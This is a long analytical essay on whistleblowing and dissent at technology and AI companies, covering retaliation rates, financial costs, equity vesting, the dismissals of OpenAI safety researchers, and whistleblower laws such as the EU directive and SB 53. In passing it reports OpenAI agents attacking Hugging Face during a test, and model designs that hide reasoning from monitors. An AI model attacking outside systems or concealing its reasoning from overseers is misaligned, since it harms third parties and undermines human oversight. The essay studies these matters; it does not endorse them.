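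Béjar testified that Instagram's safety features were "designed to fail", because most people never turn on an optional setting. A week later Meta reached a settlement with the states that addressed the fault he described, agreeing to limits that apply unless a parent turns them off. His testimony was probably not decisive, since the states had presumably been negotiating for some time and had said that penalties could reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

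A child who was 13 when Haugen came forward was about 18 when Meta settled five years later, and too old for most of the new protections. Haugen had years of frank internal studies to copy, and her disclosure may have made the next one harder by leaving later whistleblowers with much less. According to a news report reposted by Currier, Meta began clamping down on its research teams after she spoke. *Google’s Slap on the Wrist, New Meta Whistleblowers Make Waves*, by the Tech Oversight Project, a group that campaigns against large technology companies, cites a Washington Post investigation into what followed. According to that account, Meta wanted lawyers to use attorney-client privilege to conceal sensitive research, and researchers to avoid words such as "illegal".

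### What separated the objections that changed a decision

Workers often failed even when they objected before a decision was final. Truman could still have called off the bombing, Uber could have paused its tests, and Boeing could have stopped its production line. Google had not yet signed the 2026 contract when staff began to oppose it. Of the decisions that were still open, only the Maven renewal went the objectors' way. Haugen succeeded without a pending decision, partly because a company can change an app's settings long after launch, while the bombing could not be undone.

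Documents didn't persuade managers by themselves. Miller sent accident figures, and Pierson sent the factory's own measurements, to the people responsible for the plans they were criticising. Haugen's documents reached attorneys general and courts, which could demand more evidence and impose penalties. That power matters more than independence alone. The Interim Committee had the authority to act on the Franck Report and read it in time, but disagreed with it.

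The 2018 protest probably succeeded because thousands of staff who were hard to replace asked for something Google could grant without losing much. Google DeepMind's researchers were surely still valuable in 2026, but by then the contracts were larger and the government had punished a company for refusing. How much Google stood to lose by agreeing therefore explains the two outcomes better than the timing of the protests does. The same explanation fits Boeing, where Pierson wanted to stop a factory that was trying to build 52 aircraft a month.

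Uber doesn't fit, because a second person in each car was affordable and the company still hadn't acted when Herzberg died. It is the only one of the five cases where a few more weeks might have been enough. Pierson had almost five months before the first crash, and repeating the same request to the same executive for more of that time would probably have achieved nothing. He might have done better to take the factory's figures to the board while he still worked there and could look up answers to the board's questions.

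## What dissent costs, and when the costs fall

Robbie Miller sent his warning to Uber shortly before he left, and Ed Pierson first wrote to the head of Boeing's 737 programme less than two months before he retired. An employer can do little to threaten people who are about to leave. Most objectors could lose years of salary, and many at AI companies could also lose unvested shares. How much they could lose, and when, affects whether they object early, late or not at all.

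### How often employers retaliate

Beri and Baker studied 30 well-known whistleblowers and found that 57 to 67 per cent faced retaliation. The record was unclear for some people, so the lower figure in each range includes only the clear cases and the higher one adds the unclear ones. Harassment was the most common form of retaliation (27 to 37 per cent), followed by unjust dismissal (20 to 30 per cent). At least four whistleblowers received death threats.

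Whistleblowing harmed the careers of 43 to 57 per cent of the sample, made little or no difference to 23 to 40 per cent, and helped 17 to 30 per cent. Erin Brockovich, one of those it helped, received $2.5 million from a settlement with Pacific Gas and Electric, a Californian energy company, and now campaigns for clean water. But she never worked for the company and is one of only two people in the sample who were definitely outsiders, so an employee can infer very little from her success.

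The sample's bias towards famous successes could skew these figures in either direction. Fame can bring job offers that an unknown objector never gets, but a brutal dismissal can also help make a case famous.

Other studies give rates of retaliation from 22 to 82 per cent. The lowest comes from a 2011 survey of American workers, summarised by the CFA Institute. In a 2010 study of large corporate frauds by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, 82 per cent of 17 employees who had exposed a fraud had lost their job, quit under duress or seen their responsibilities change significantly, according to *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021).

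Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello (2010), in *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies*, interviewed 26 people, 22 of them employees, who had helped the US government win settlements from drug companies. All had sued under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue over fraud against the government and keep part of the money recovered. Dey and colleagues studied a much larger group of employees who had sued under the same law, whether or not they won.

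| Study | Who was counted | Share who met retaliation | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 workforce survey | American workers who had reported any wrongdoing | 22% | Whatever the worker considered retaliation |
| Beri and Baker | 30 well-known whistleblowers | 57–67% | Harassment, dismissal, threats and similar acts |
| Dey and colleagues | Employees who sued over fraud against the government | About 79% | Whatever the employee described in the lawsuit |
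| Dyck and co-authors | 17 employees who exposed large frauds | 82% | Dismissal, forced resignation or changed duties |
| Kesselheim and colleagues | 22 employees of drug companies | 82% | Any pressure, including bribes |

The seriousness of the accusation probably explains much of the difference. A survey of ordinary workers includes someone who reported a colleague's false expense claim and was thanked. The frauds in the other studies were worth millions, and senior managers were often responsible for them.

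The studies also count different things. The two figures of 82 per cent match only by coincidence, because Kesselheim and colleagues included four people whose employers tried to win them over with money or promotion. Figures for dismissal alone are much closer together. Five of the 22 drug-company employees (23 per cent) lost their jobs, which is within Beri and Baker's range for unjust dismissal. On the British advice line, 29 per cent of callers who described management's response said they had lost their jobs. Dey and colleagues found dismissals in more than a third of their cases.

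Nearly all of this evidence comes from the whistleblowers. Fulcrum Inquiry (2007) quotes an earlier version of the corporate fraud study in which the 82 per cent had "alleged" that they suffered these consequences. An employee who is suing has a reason to describe a deserved dismissal as retaliation, though employers have at least as strong a reason to deny retaliation. The true rates could therefore be somewhat lower than the whistleblowers' accounts suggest, but they are unlikely to be near zero.

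The workforce survey is probably the better guide for a tester who tells her manager about a failed safety test, but the higher figures are a better guide if she accuses the chief executive of hiding that test from a regulator.

### Income, health and later work

Dey and colleagues offer the best evidence on lasting financial costs. They used court records to identify about 1,600 employees who had filed whistleblower lawsuits between 1994 and 2012, and traced up to 1,168 of them. They compared these whistleblowers with people of the same sex and similar age who had held similar jobs at the same firm. One, five and ten years after the lawsuit, the whistleblowers' incomes were 7.3 to 8.6 per cent lower, a loss of $5,500 to $6,500 a year. The whistleblowers were more likely to face court judgments and creditors' claims on their property in the short term, but no more likely to go bankrupt. The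 researchers found no meaningful differences in divorces.

They also found career profiles for 89 of the whistleblowers on a professional networking site. On average, these people had a new job within about a year. The new job was at least as good as the old one for 52 per cent and worse for 10 per cent, while 21 per cent became self-employed. About eight years after the lawsuit, 42 per cent were working in a different industry.

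The drug-company employees reported far worse consequences. At least eight of the 22 said the financial effects were devastating, and one lost two houses, several cars and all their retirement savings. Six reported divorce, severe marital strain or other family conflict. Thirteen of the people interviewed had health problems that they attributed to stress, such as panic attacks, insomnia and migraines. Only two of the 22 employees still worked in the drug industry afterwards.

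Some of this gap comes from how Dey and colleagues measured income. They couldn't see anyone's pay, so they used the median income of the neighbourhood where each person lived. Someone who loses a salary but lives on savings in the same house appears to have lost nothing, so the method probably understates the damage, especially in the first year. People whose careers suffered are also likely to be less inclined to keep an up-to-date career profile, so the study may have missed some of them. On the other hand, Kesselheim and colleagues interviewed 26 of the 42 whistleblowers they identified, and those with a painful story may have been keener to talk.

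A small average loss can also include a few very large ones. If one whistleblower in ten lost 80 per cent of her income and the rest lost nothing, the average loss would be 8 per cent, which is about what Dey and colleagues found. An objector deciding whether to speak should probably worry more about the chance of a loss that large than about the average.

The people in both studies could hope for a reward. Dey and colleagues put the expected payment at about $140,000, which would cover a loss of $6,500 a year for more than 21 years. In the drug cases the median payment was $3 million after tax and lawyers' fees, and most of the whistleblowers still thought it small for the time and damage involved. Even so, 22 of the 26 felt that their actions were important. A researcher who objects to a dangerous AI model can rarely show that taxpayers were defrauded, so she would normally bear the loss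 with no prospect of a reward.

### Weeks and years

Retaliation tends to come quickly. In a survey described by National Law Review's *Ethics Survey Underscores Challenges that Corporate Whistleblowers Face*, 72 per cent of the employees who said they had faced retaliation said it happened within three weeks of their first report. Most workers first report a problem inside the company, so much of the retaliation probably comes before any journalist or regulator has heard of them.

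Some of the harm to dissenters comes even earlier. Eleven of the 26 people in the drug cases at first refused to take part in the schemes that later led to the lawsuits. The employees among them said their results then fell behind those of colleagues who used the illegal marketing. An engineer who insists on extra tests could similarly miss deadlines that her colleagues meet, and get a poor performance review before she formally complains.

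Other burdens last for years. The drug cases took an average of 4.9 years from filing to closure, and one person spent about 30 hours a week on a case during the first few years. Some whistleblowers had hoped to stay anonymous while the court kept their lawsuits secret, but their earlier complaints inside their companies made them obvious suspects.

This complicates the usual advice to start with a manager. Internal reporting is the gentlest step for the company, but it may get the worker punished and identify her as the source if she later leaks. Once she has been punished for it, going further may harm her less than she expects, because the company has already used its main threats, but it will still do some harm. Five of the drug-company employees said that employers had blackballed them. One was about to become another company's national trainer when a vice-president had security remove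 them from the building.

Neither Beri and Baker nor Kesselheim and colleagues compare people who objected early in a product's life with people who objected late. The drug study does show a large difference between employees and outsiders. None of the four outsiders reported the personal problems that employees described, and none changed jobs. That favours speaking after leaving, but the sample is very small, and these outsiders had never depended on the companies for a reference.

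### An invented vesting date

Shares can make speaking out far more expensive in one month than in the next. Suppose a private AI company promises a researcher shares worth $1.6 million. They vest, meaning they become hers, in four equal parts on 1 March of each year, and she has already received two. In January she decides the company's next model is too dangerous to launch, and she wants to resign and say so. The company plans to list its shares on a stock exchange on 1 September.

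If she leaves on 1 January, she has worked ten of the twelve months needed to receive the next quarter of her shares, so she loses about $333,000 that she has in a sense already earned. The table also shows her loss for other leaving dates. The last row is for an unusually harsh contract, under which she keeps no shares unless she still works there on the day of the listing.

| Date of leaving | Shares lost for work already done | What waiting would bring |
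|---|---|---|
| 1 January, two months before vesting | $333,000 | $400,000 for two more months |
| 2 March, the day after vesting | Almost nothing | $400,000 for twelve more months |
| 1 August, a month before the listing | $167,000 | $400,000 for seven more months |
| 1 August, under the harsh contract | $1,367,000 | $1.2 million for one more month |

In January, waiting to resign earns her $200,000 a month on top of her salary. On 2 March that falls to about $33,000 a month, so early March is by far the cheapest time to resign. Waiting until then does little harm if the model launches in April, but if it launches in February, she will be resigning over a model that is already on sale.

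The larger danger is that she may keep finding another date to wait for. After March, she may wait for the listing in September. If the company then bars employees from selling shares for six months, she may wait until the following March, when her last quarter also vests. None of these delays is very long, but they add up to fourteen months, enough time for a company that launches a model every three or four months to launch about four. She could stay quiet for money, much as James Thomson's colleagues in Washington stayed quiet to preserve their influence.

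Vesting can delay internal objections too, because dismissal would cost her the same shares as resignation. If a blunt memo to the chief executive had a 10 per cent chance of getting her fired, sending it on the last day of February would cost her an average of $40,000 in shares she was about to own. Sending it two days later would cost her almost nothing. A company that wanted to hear objections promptly could let shares vest every month, so that she never had more than about $33,000 of earned shares at risk.

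The prospect of losing equity doesn't keep every worker quiet. Jacob Coxon said he left Anthropic before any of his shares vested, and Daniel Kokotajlo said he gave up equity in OpenAI to be able to criticise it, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. But people who wait for their shares to vest seldom announce it, so nobody knows how many do.

### Timnit Gebru and Ryan Beiermeister

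Dismissal is often the most serious consequence of objecting, and the hardest to trace to the objection. Companies almost never say they fired someone for objecting, and the person may also have broken rules.

Timnit Gebru said Google fired her, while Google said she had resigned. Gebru, one of the best-known Black women in AI research, co-led Google's ethical AI team. In late 2020 Google asked her to withdraw a paper she had co-written on the risks of large language models, or to remove its employees' names. She set conditions for doing so, and said that if Google couldn't meet them she would work out a date to leave. She also emailed an internal group, criticising how the company treated women and minority staff. Google replied that it accepted her resignation immediately, and that parts of the email were inconsistent with what it expected of a manager.

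Google's description of her departure as a resignation is hard to accept in full, because offering to discuss a leaving date is not the same as resigning that day. But her conditions let the company claim she had resigned, which a plain refusal would not have done. Google also said the paper had ignored relevant research. Drafts are often rejected for that reason, but it is less usual for the author's employment to end within days.

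Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice-president of product policy, opposed the company's plan to let adults have sexual conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI fired her in January 2026, before the planned launch. A male colleague had accused her of sex discrimination, according to *OpenAI executive who opposed ChatGPT "adult mode" fired over sex discrimination claim* (Thubron, 2026). She called the allegation "absolutely false". OpenAI said that she had made valuable contributions and that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

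Beiermeister had also told colleagues that the safeguards against child exploitation material were too weak, and that the company couldn't reliably keep adult content from teenagers, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"*. Landymore hints, without offering evidence, that the accusation was connected with a mentoring programme for women that Beiermeister had started. An advisory council on wellbeing had also asked OpenAI to reconsider the launch. Without knowing what the colleague alleged or how OpenAI investigated, an outsider can't tell whether the company punished an objector or dealt properly with a complaint.

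Neither these two cases nor the larger studies can establish whether women or Black workers suffer more for objecting. Beri and Baker's sample contains only eight or nine women, and they report its sex, age and education but not race. Dey and colleagues matched each whistleblower with someone of the same sex, which keeps pay differences between men and women from distorting the result but doesn't show which sex loses more. There is some reason to expect a difference, because managers respond better to employees with more status, which puts anyone whom colleagues take less seriously at a disadvantage. Gebru's case suggests a further problem for workers who also object to how they are treated. She complained about both Google's handling of her research and its treatment of staff like her, and the company could cite the tone of the second complaint without defending its response to the first.

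### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

OpenAI fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. All three worked on safety or on making models follow human intentions. They had argued internally against new designs that would let models reason without writing down their steps, because people can now catch some misbehaviour by reading those steps.

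Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives the fullest account. In August, Balesni and others drafted a proposal for AI companies to agree not to build such models. Balesni discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He says that OpenAI also authorised him to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, and that he sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets. Korbak was the main technical contact for METR's investigation of how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

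On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but made less of its thinking visible. OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security staff questioned the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Some had used the encrypted messaging app Signal to chat with Greenblatt and had set the messages to delete automatically. About a week later OpenAI called the three into separate meetings at the same hour and dismissed them.

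OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company told NPR that they had done so more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, OpenAI's research leaders wrote that the company forgives good-faith mistakes and has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They also said they agreed with the researchers about keeping models' reasoning readable. A spokeswoman said OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

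OpenAI had an obvious interest in stopping leaks, since the design of its models is among its most valuable secrets. Anthropic's agreement to give METR's staff nearly the same access as employees also excludes model designs. But OpenAI has not said publicly what information any of the three mishandled. It says it generally keeps employment matters private. That protects former employees as well as the company, but these three had asked for specifics.

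The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI and say they never received a written explanation. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he had been talking too much to outside safety organisations. Korbak said the company objected to how he had communicated with METR. "[T]alking to METR was my job," he wrote, in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was that he had spent months warning about losing the ability to monitor models. He also says disappearing messages are ordinary security practice in Silicon Valley. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information.

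Wang received a different explanation, that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says she had once needed access for her work and had asked the company to remove it nearly a year earlier. She says she then opened a sensitive message by mistake in September, reported it immediately and told nobody what it contained. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what Wang did wrong.

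Soon after the dismissals, Nolan (2026) cautioned in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that the information at issue might have had nothing to do with OpenAI's safety incidents. But it may be impossible to separate the two subjects completely, because the researchers were objecting to a kind of model design and OpenAI was investigating a leak about model design. Anyone who discussed the danger with an outsider came close to discussing the secret, even if they took care not to reveal it.

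I think both accounts could be partly true. An honest search for a leak would begin with the employees who talk to outsiders most, and at OpenAI those included the safety researchers. Managers tired of hearing from them might also have judged them more harshly than a well-liked engineer who had done the same thing. Balesni has said that part of him hopes it was just a badly run investigation by exhausted people, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

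The timing is weaker evidence of retaliation here than usual, because people who object every month will always have objected recently. It would be more useful to know what happened to the other employees whom security staff questioned. The researchers' account would be more convincing if some of those employees had also used Signal with outsiders and kept their jobs, and OpenAI's would be more convincing if it had fired people on unrelated teams for the same conduct. OpenAI did fire another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in April 2024 over an alleged leak, but that case is similarly disputed, because he says he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

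The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR, but on 16 November it signed agreements with METR and three other outside assessors, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* argues that the terms fall well short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September. Assessors can't read the company's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits which employees they can talk to. All three researchers publicly criticised the arrangement. California sued OpenAI at about the same time, alleging a culture that put growth ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The lawsuit may bring out documents about how the company treated its safety staff.

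### The colleagues who watch

A dismissal can silence people the company never accused of anything. Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or to raise safety concerns. Wang worried that employees would not tell auditors "what's really going on". OpenAI replied that its staff argue about safety every day, often very critically.

Neither side is well placed to measure fear among OpenAI's staff. The researchers presumably hear most from friends who sympathise with them, and employees who are afraid of OpenAI's leaders are unlikely to tell them. Fortune reported in 2024 that Kokotajlo had noticed a "chilling effect" on OpenAI staff who wanted to publish research on the risks of highly capable AI. That was more than two years before these dismissals, so they can't be the only cause of any fear.

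Fear of retaliation keeps some workers quiet, but not all. In the 2011 survey, 46 per cent of those who saw wrongdoing and did not report it gave this fear as a reason. At least 43 per cent of Beri and Baker's whistleblowers had to overcome the same fear, and at least 40 per cent doubted that anyone would act on what they reported. Gebru's departure led more than 2,000 Google employees to sign a protest letter, and some resigned. Google then fired Margaret Mitchell, who had led the ethical AI team with Gebru, saying that she had moved confidential files out of the company. Employees who saw this may have concluded that signing a letter with thousands of others was safer than looking for evidence alone.

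OpenAI's staff could also draw a narrower lesson from the October dismissals, which is to use only approved channels when talking to outsiders. That would do little harm if the channels worked and everyone knew the rules. Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for how employees deal with auditors. Such rules would protect secrets and make it harder for a company to punish an employee for objecting while claiming the punishment was for a leak.

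The new assessments at OpenAI depend partly on employees' willingness to talk. Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. An employee may therefore have to point the assessors to a document, which takes more courage than talking. Assessors could at least find out how frightened people are by giving staff the same short anonymous survey every few months. If answers became more guarded after a dismissal, that would be better evidence of its effect on staff than either side's word.

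### Who finds work again

Prominent AI dissenters have often done better than the drug-company employees. Anthropic hired Jan Leike soon after he left OpenAI. A year after leaving Google, Gebru founded an independent research institute with money from charitable foundations. Kokotajlo's forecasts have given him a much larger audience than he had as an employee.

Some people leave partly so they can speak more freely and persuasively. Miles Brundage led a team at OpenAI that worked on preparing the company and society for highly capable AI. When he resigned in October 2024, he said the company had placed growing limits on what he could publish, as Fortune (2024) reported. He planned to start or join a non-profit organisation, partly because people often dismiss warnings from industry as hype and he expected to be more persuasive outside the company.

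AI researchers have advantages that sales staff at a drug company lack. Their skills are scarce, rival companies compete for them, and charitable funders pay for work on AI safety. But Beri and Baker point out that the AI industry is small and its members know one another socially, which puts objectors at a disadvantage. An objector may find a new job within a week but still lose most of her friends. These ties also make it easy for a manager to warn a competitor about her without writing anything down.

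The successes are also the cases outsiders can see. When a well-known researcher changes jobs, journalists report it. A junior engineer who objects, loses her job and gets no replies to her next thirty applications will probably never learn why, and has nothing to show a journalist. Objecting is therefore safer for senior workers, which gives young workers a reason to wait until they have built a reputation. By then, though, they will usually have a mortgage, a larger salary and more unvested shares.

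## What contracts and laws allow, and at which moment

Technology workers often sign away some of their freedom to object before they have anything to object to. The employment contract usually contains a confidentiality clause, which forbids them to reveal the company's secrets even after they leave. It may also contain an arbitration clause, which sends disputes with the employer to a private hearing instead of a court, so colleagues and journalists may never hear about them. A non-disparagement clause, which forbids even true criticism that reveals no secrets, is often added later, in the exit paperwork.

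American law limits how companies can use these clauses. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a worker may disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, bars companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people from reporting possible securities violations to it. Neither rule gives much protection to a worker who is worried about a dangerous but lawful product, and neither lets her take a secret to a newspaper.

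### OpenAI's exit agreements

When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in the spring of 2024, keeping his freedom to criticise the company meant risking most of what he had earned there. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) report in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that he refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, which put nearly $2 million in vested equity at risk.

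Employees normally keep their vested shares whatever they say later. But OpenAI was not listed on a stock exchange, so staff could sell their equity only when the company arranged a sale. In its exit papers, OpenAI also threatened the equity of anyone who refused to sign. William Saunders told a Senate committee that signers also had to keep the agreement itself secret, according to San Francisco Public Press. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether former staff rarely criticised OpenAI because they were content or because they had signed.

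OpenAI backed down within days of a May 2024 report by the news site Vox. Sam Altman said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the clause allowing it. OpenAI then removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released most former employees from the non-disparagement promises they had already made.

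Kokotajlo's refusal quickly changed a decision at OpenAI, though the decision concerned a contract rather than a product. The concession cost OpenAI little money, and the threat had depended on secrecy, because a company that recruits idealistic researchers can hardly defend such a clause in public. The timing probably helped too, because the leaders of OpenAI's superalignment team resigned that same week, so reporters were already asking why people were leaving. Kokotajlo could not have counted on any of this when he refused to sign.

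In June 2024 he and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to stop using contracts or threats to vested equity to prevent criticism about risks. They also wanted an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and a culture that tolerates open criticism. They asked companies not to punish people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

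The letter's signers accepted that workers should first use an adequate anonymous process once one existed, but wanted them to be free to go straight to the public until then. That is reasonable, since it gives companies a reason to build the process. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns four months after the letter, and California has since required the largest developers to have an anonymous channel. The request about publishing confidential information has made the least progress. Neither California's law nor the main bill in Congress expressly protects public disclosure.

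### Dangers that break no law

The signers also complained that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them, because the risks they feared were not yet illegal and these laws protect people who report violations. California's general whistleblower statute, which is typical, protects any employees who report something to the authorities or to a manager if they have reasonable cause to believe that it breaks a law or regulation.

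A requirement like this favours late objections. At the design stage the company may not have broken any rule, and the relevant rule may not even exist, since legislators often write one only after people have been hurt. Sayidali and colleagues point out that America's financial whistleblower laws followed disasters, with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act coming after the collapse of the energy company Enron and the Dodd-Frank Act after the 2008 financial crisis. Collingridge's dilemma therefore has a legal counterpart, because a harmful product may not break any law while it is still easy to change.

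Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the gap with the OpenAI test that ended in the attack on Hugging Face. They think it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who foresaw the attack and warned a government body. Their reasons are that she would have been reporting something that might happen, and that it was not obvious which law the company was breaking by running the test.

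American law has had a broader standard for decades, but mainly for government employees, who can report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety even if nobody has broken a law. New York uses nearly the same wording for private employers. A worker there must normally make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor before going to a public body, unless, for example, the danger is imminent or she reasonably believes the employer would destroy evidence.

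One argument for protecting only reports of violations is that a judge can compare what a company did with what a statute says, while deciding whether a product was dangerous may mean settling the dispute that divided the engineer and her managers. The New York standard reduces this problem but does not remove it. The worker has to show only that her belief about the danger was reasonable, so she is still protected if it was wrong.

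### Whom to tell first, and how soon to complain

Whom a worker tells first can determine whether the law protects her. Paul Somers, a vice-president at the property company Digital Realty, told senior managers that he suspected breaches of securities law. The company fired him before he had told the SEC. He sued under the Dodd-Frank Act, but the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously against him in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) because the act defines a whistleblower as someone who provides information to the SEC.

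Somers might have used the Sarbanes-Oxley Act instead, since it protects reports to managers, but he had missed its 180-day deadline for complaining to the Department of Labor. Dodd-Frank allows at least six years, lets the worker go directly to court and doubles any back pay, but it protected only people who had gone outside the company. Workers who followed the traditional advice to start with a manager therefore had weaker protection.

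Under the ruling, a worker can still report to both her manager and the SEC. Dodd-Frank protects her even if the company punishes her for the internal report, as long as she contacted the SEC before the punishment. She could make both reports on the same morning. For an AI researcher, though, both laws help only when the danger is connected with something like fraud, for example if the company told investors that a model had passed tests it had failed.

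Other deadlines are shorter. Under the main federal safety law, a worker whose employer punishes her for complaining about workplace hazards has 30 days to complain to OSHA. The aviation whistleblower law allows 90 days. David Lochridge complained 14 days after OceanGate fired him, within all of these limits.

These deadlines start when the worker is punished, not when she notices the danger, so objecting early doesn't help her meet them, and she can lose her claim if she waits too long after the punishment. In the survey described earlier, most workers who met retaliation said it came within three weeks of their first report. With a 30-day limit, such a worker could lose her claim within about seven weeks of that report, perhaps while she is still negotiating her exit and hoping to keep a good reference.

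A worker who complains in time still has to link the punishment to her report. Companies usually give another reason, as OpenAI did when it dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026. Several whistleblower laws therefore divide the burden of proof. The worker must show that her report was probably a contributing factor in the decision, which is easier than showing that it was the only or main reason. The employer must then show by clear and convincing evidence, a considerably higher standard, that it would have done the same anyway.

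Suppose a company fires an engineer two weeks after she reports a failed test, and says it fired her for copying files to her own laptop. If an email shows that her manager was angry about the report, she has probably met her burden of proof. The company then needs strong evidence that it fires people for copying files, such as records of other employees it dismissed for the same reason. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court confirmed that a worker suing under Sarbanes-Oxley does not also have to prove that the employer meant to retaliate.

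This arrangement makes a dated, written objection valuable in court even if it changed nobody's mind. A worker who objected only in conversation may struggle to prove that she reported anything before the company began to find fault with her.

### When Europeans may go public

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 has the most detailed rules about when a worker may go public. It protects people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields, including breaches that are very likely but have not yet happened. It covers employees, former workers, contractors and job applicants. The directive encourages them to report internally first, but they may go directly to a public authority.

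Public disclosure has stricter conditions. A worker can go public if she has reported to an authority, with or without an internal report first, and nobody has taken appropriate action in time. The authority generally has three months, or up to six if it can justify the delay. She can go public at once if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage. She can also do so if reporting to the authority would probably bring retaliation or achieve little, for example because someone might destroy the evidence.

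These conditions resemble the relaxed version of De George's, but they make an important improvement by telling the worker how long to wait. The wait is still long at a company that launches a model every three or four months. If she gives her employer three months and then an authority six, the company might launch two or three more models before she can speak publicly. The exception for irreversible damage could matter more in AI than in most industries. A plan to publish the weights of a dangerous model would seem to qualify, but courts will have to decide how certain the danger must be.

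Since 2 August 2026, the directive has applied to reports of breaches of the EU AI Act. The act requires companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and to report serious incidents. This closes much of the gap that worried the Right to Warn signers. A careless risk assessment can itself be a breach, so an engineer can report it before a model harms anyone.

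The European Commission's AI Office opened a confidential channel for reporting violations of the AI Act in November 2025. People could use the channel for about eight months before they could rely on the EU Whistleblower Directive's protection for reports about the act. The directive works through member states' national laws. An engineer in Paris can use those laws against her employer, but one in San Francisco probably can't, though she can send the AI Office a report.

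### California's SB 53

California has gone further than most American states in protecting people who warn about AI. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of the most powerful models to publish information about risks and report serious incidents. It also protects whistleblowers who report some dangers even when no law has been broken.

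That section protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal research institute, finds it unclear how many people this includes. A broad reading would include anyone who works on information security, because theft of a model can be a critical safety incident. A narrow reading might include only the part of the safety team that studies catastrophes. An employee may have to go to court to find out which reading is right, after she has already taken the risk of reporting.

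A covered employee may report a violation of the act's transparency rules or a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a risk as catastrophic if a model could contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

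Many serious dangers fall outside this definition. LawAI notes that a cyberattack does not count if a person directs the model to carry it out, however large the attack. A model that might kill hundreds of people separately and at different times does not count either. This part of the law would not help an engineer who expected a chatbot to harm teenagers one by one, in the way critics say Instagram did. The attack on Hugging Face was the right kind of incident, but it would probably have been too small to count unless an engineer could have foreseen far greater damage.

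The law also limits whom she can tell. FindLaw lists the permitted recipients:

- California's attorney general;
- a federal authority;
- a person with authority over her;
- another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem.

Journalists are not on the list, and LawAI doubts that "federal authority" includes members of Congress. The law does not require reports to be made in any particular order, so she can write to the attorney general before she tells her manager.

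It is less clear what the attorney general would do with her letter. LawAI points out that the office has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken a law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks. Lochridge had much the same problem with OSHA. SB 53 might protect an engineer from punishment for giving a warning, but there may be no one with the power to act on it.

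### The September amendments

California's legislature narrowed these protections shortly before passing the law. Early drafts covered contractors, board members and all employees. San Francisco Public Press found that between 2 and 5 September 2025, amendments replaced dozens of lines and limited protection to employees in safety roles. *SB 53* (2025), the official bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the removal of contractors among changes made "to address opposition concerns".

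Contractors do much of the testing at AI companies, and LawAI notes that SB 53 does not protect outside evaluators either. This gap matters more now that companies let such evaluators work inside them. If an employee and an outside evaluator reported the same alarming result and the company punished both, only the employee would have a claim under the law.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise. He told San Francisco Public Press that if too many people had protection, more of them might use it unfairly, and that AI companies had legitimate worries about trade secrets. But including contractors seems to add little risk to those secrets, because the law protects only reports to officials and people inside the company, not to the press, and exempts reports to the attorney general from public-records requests.

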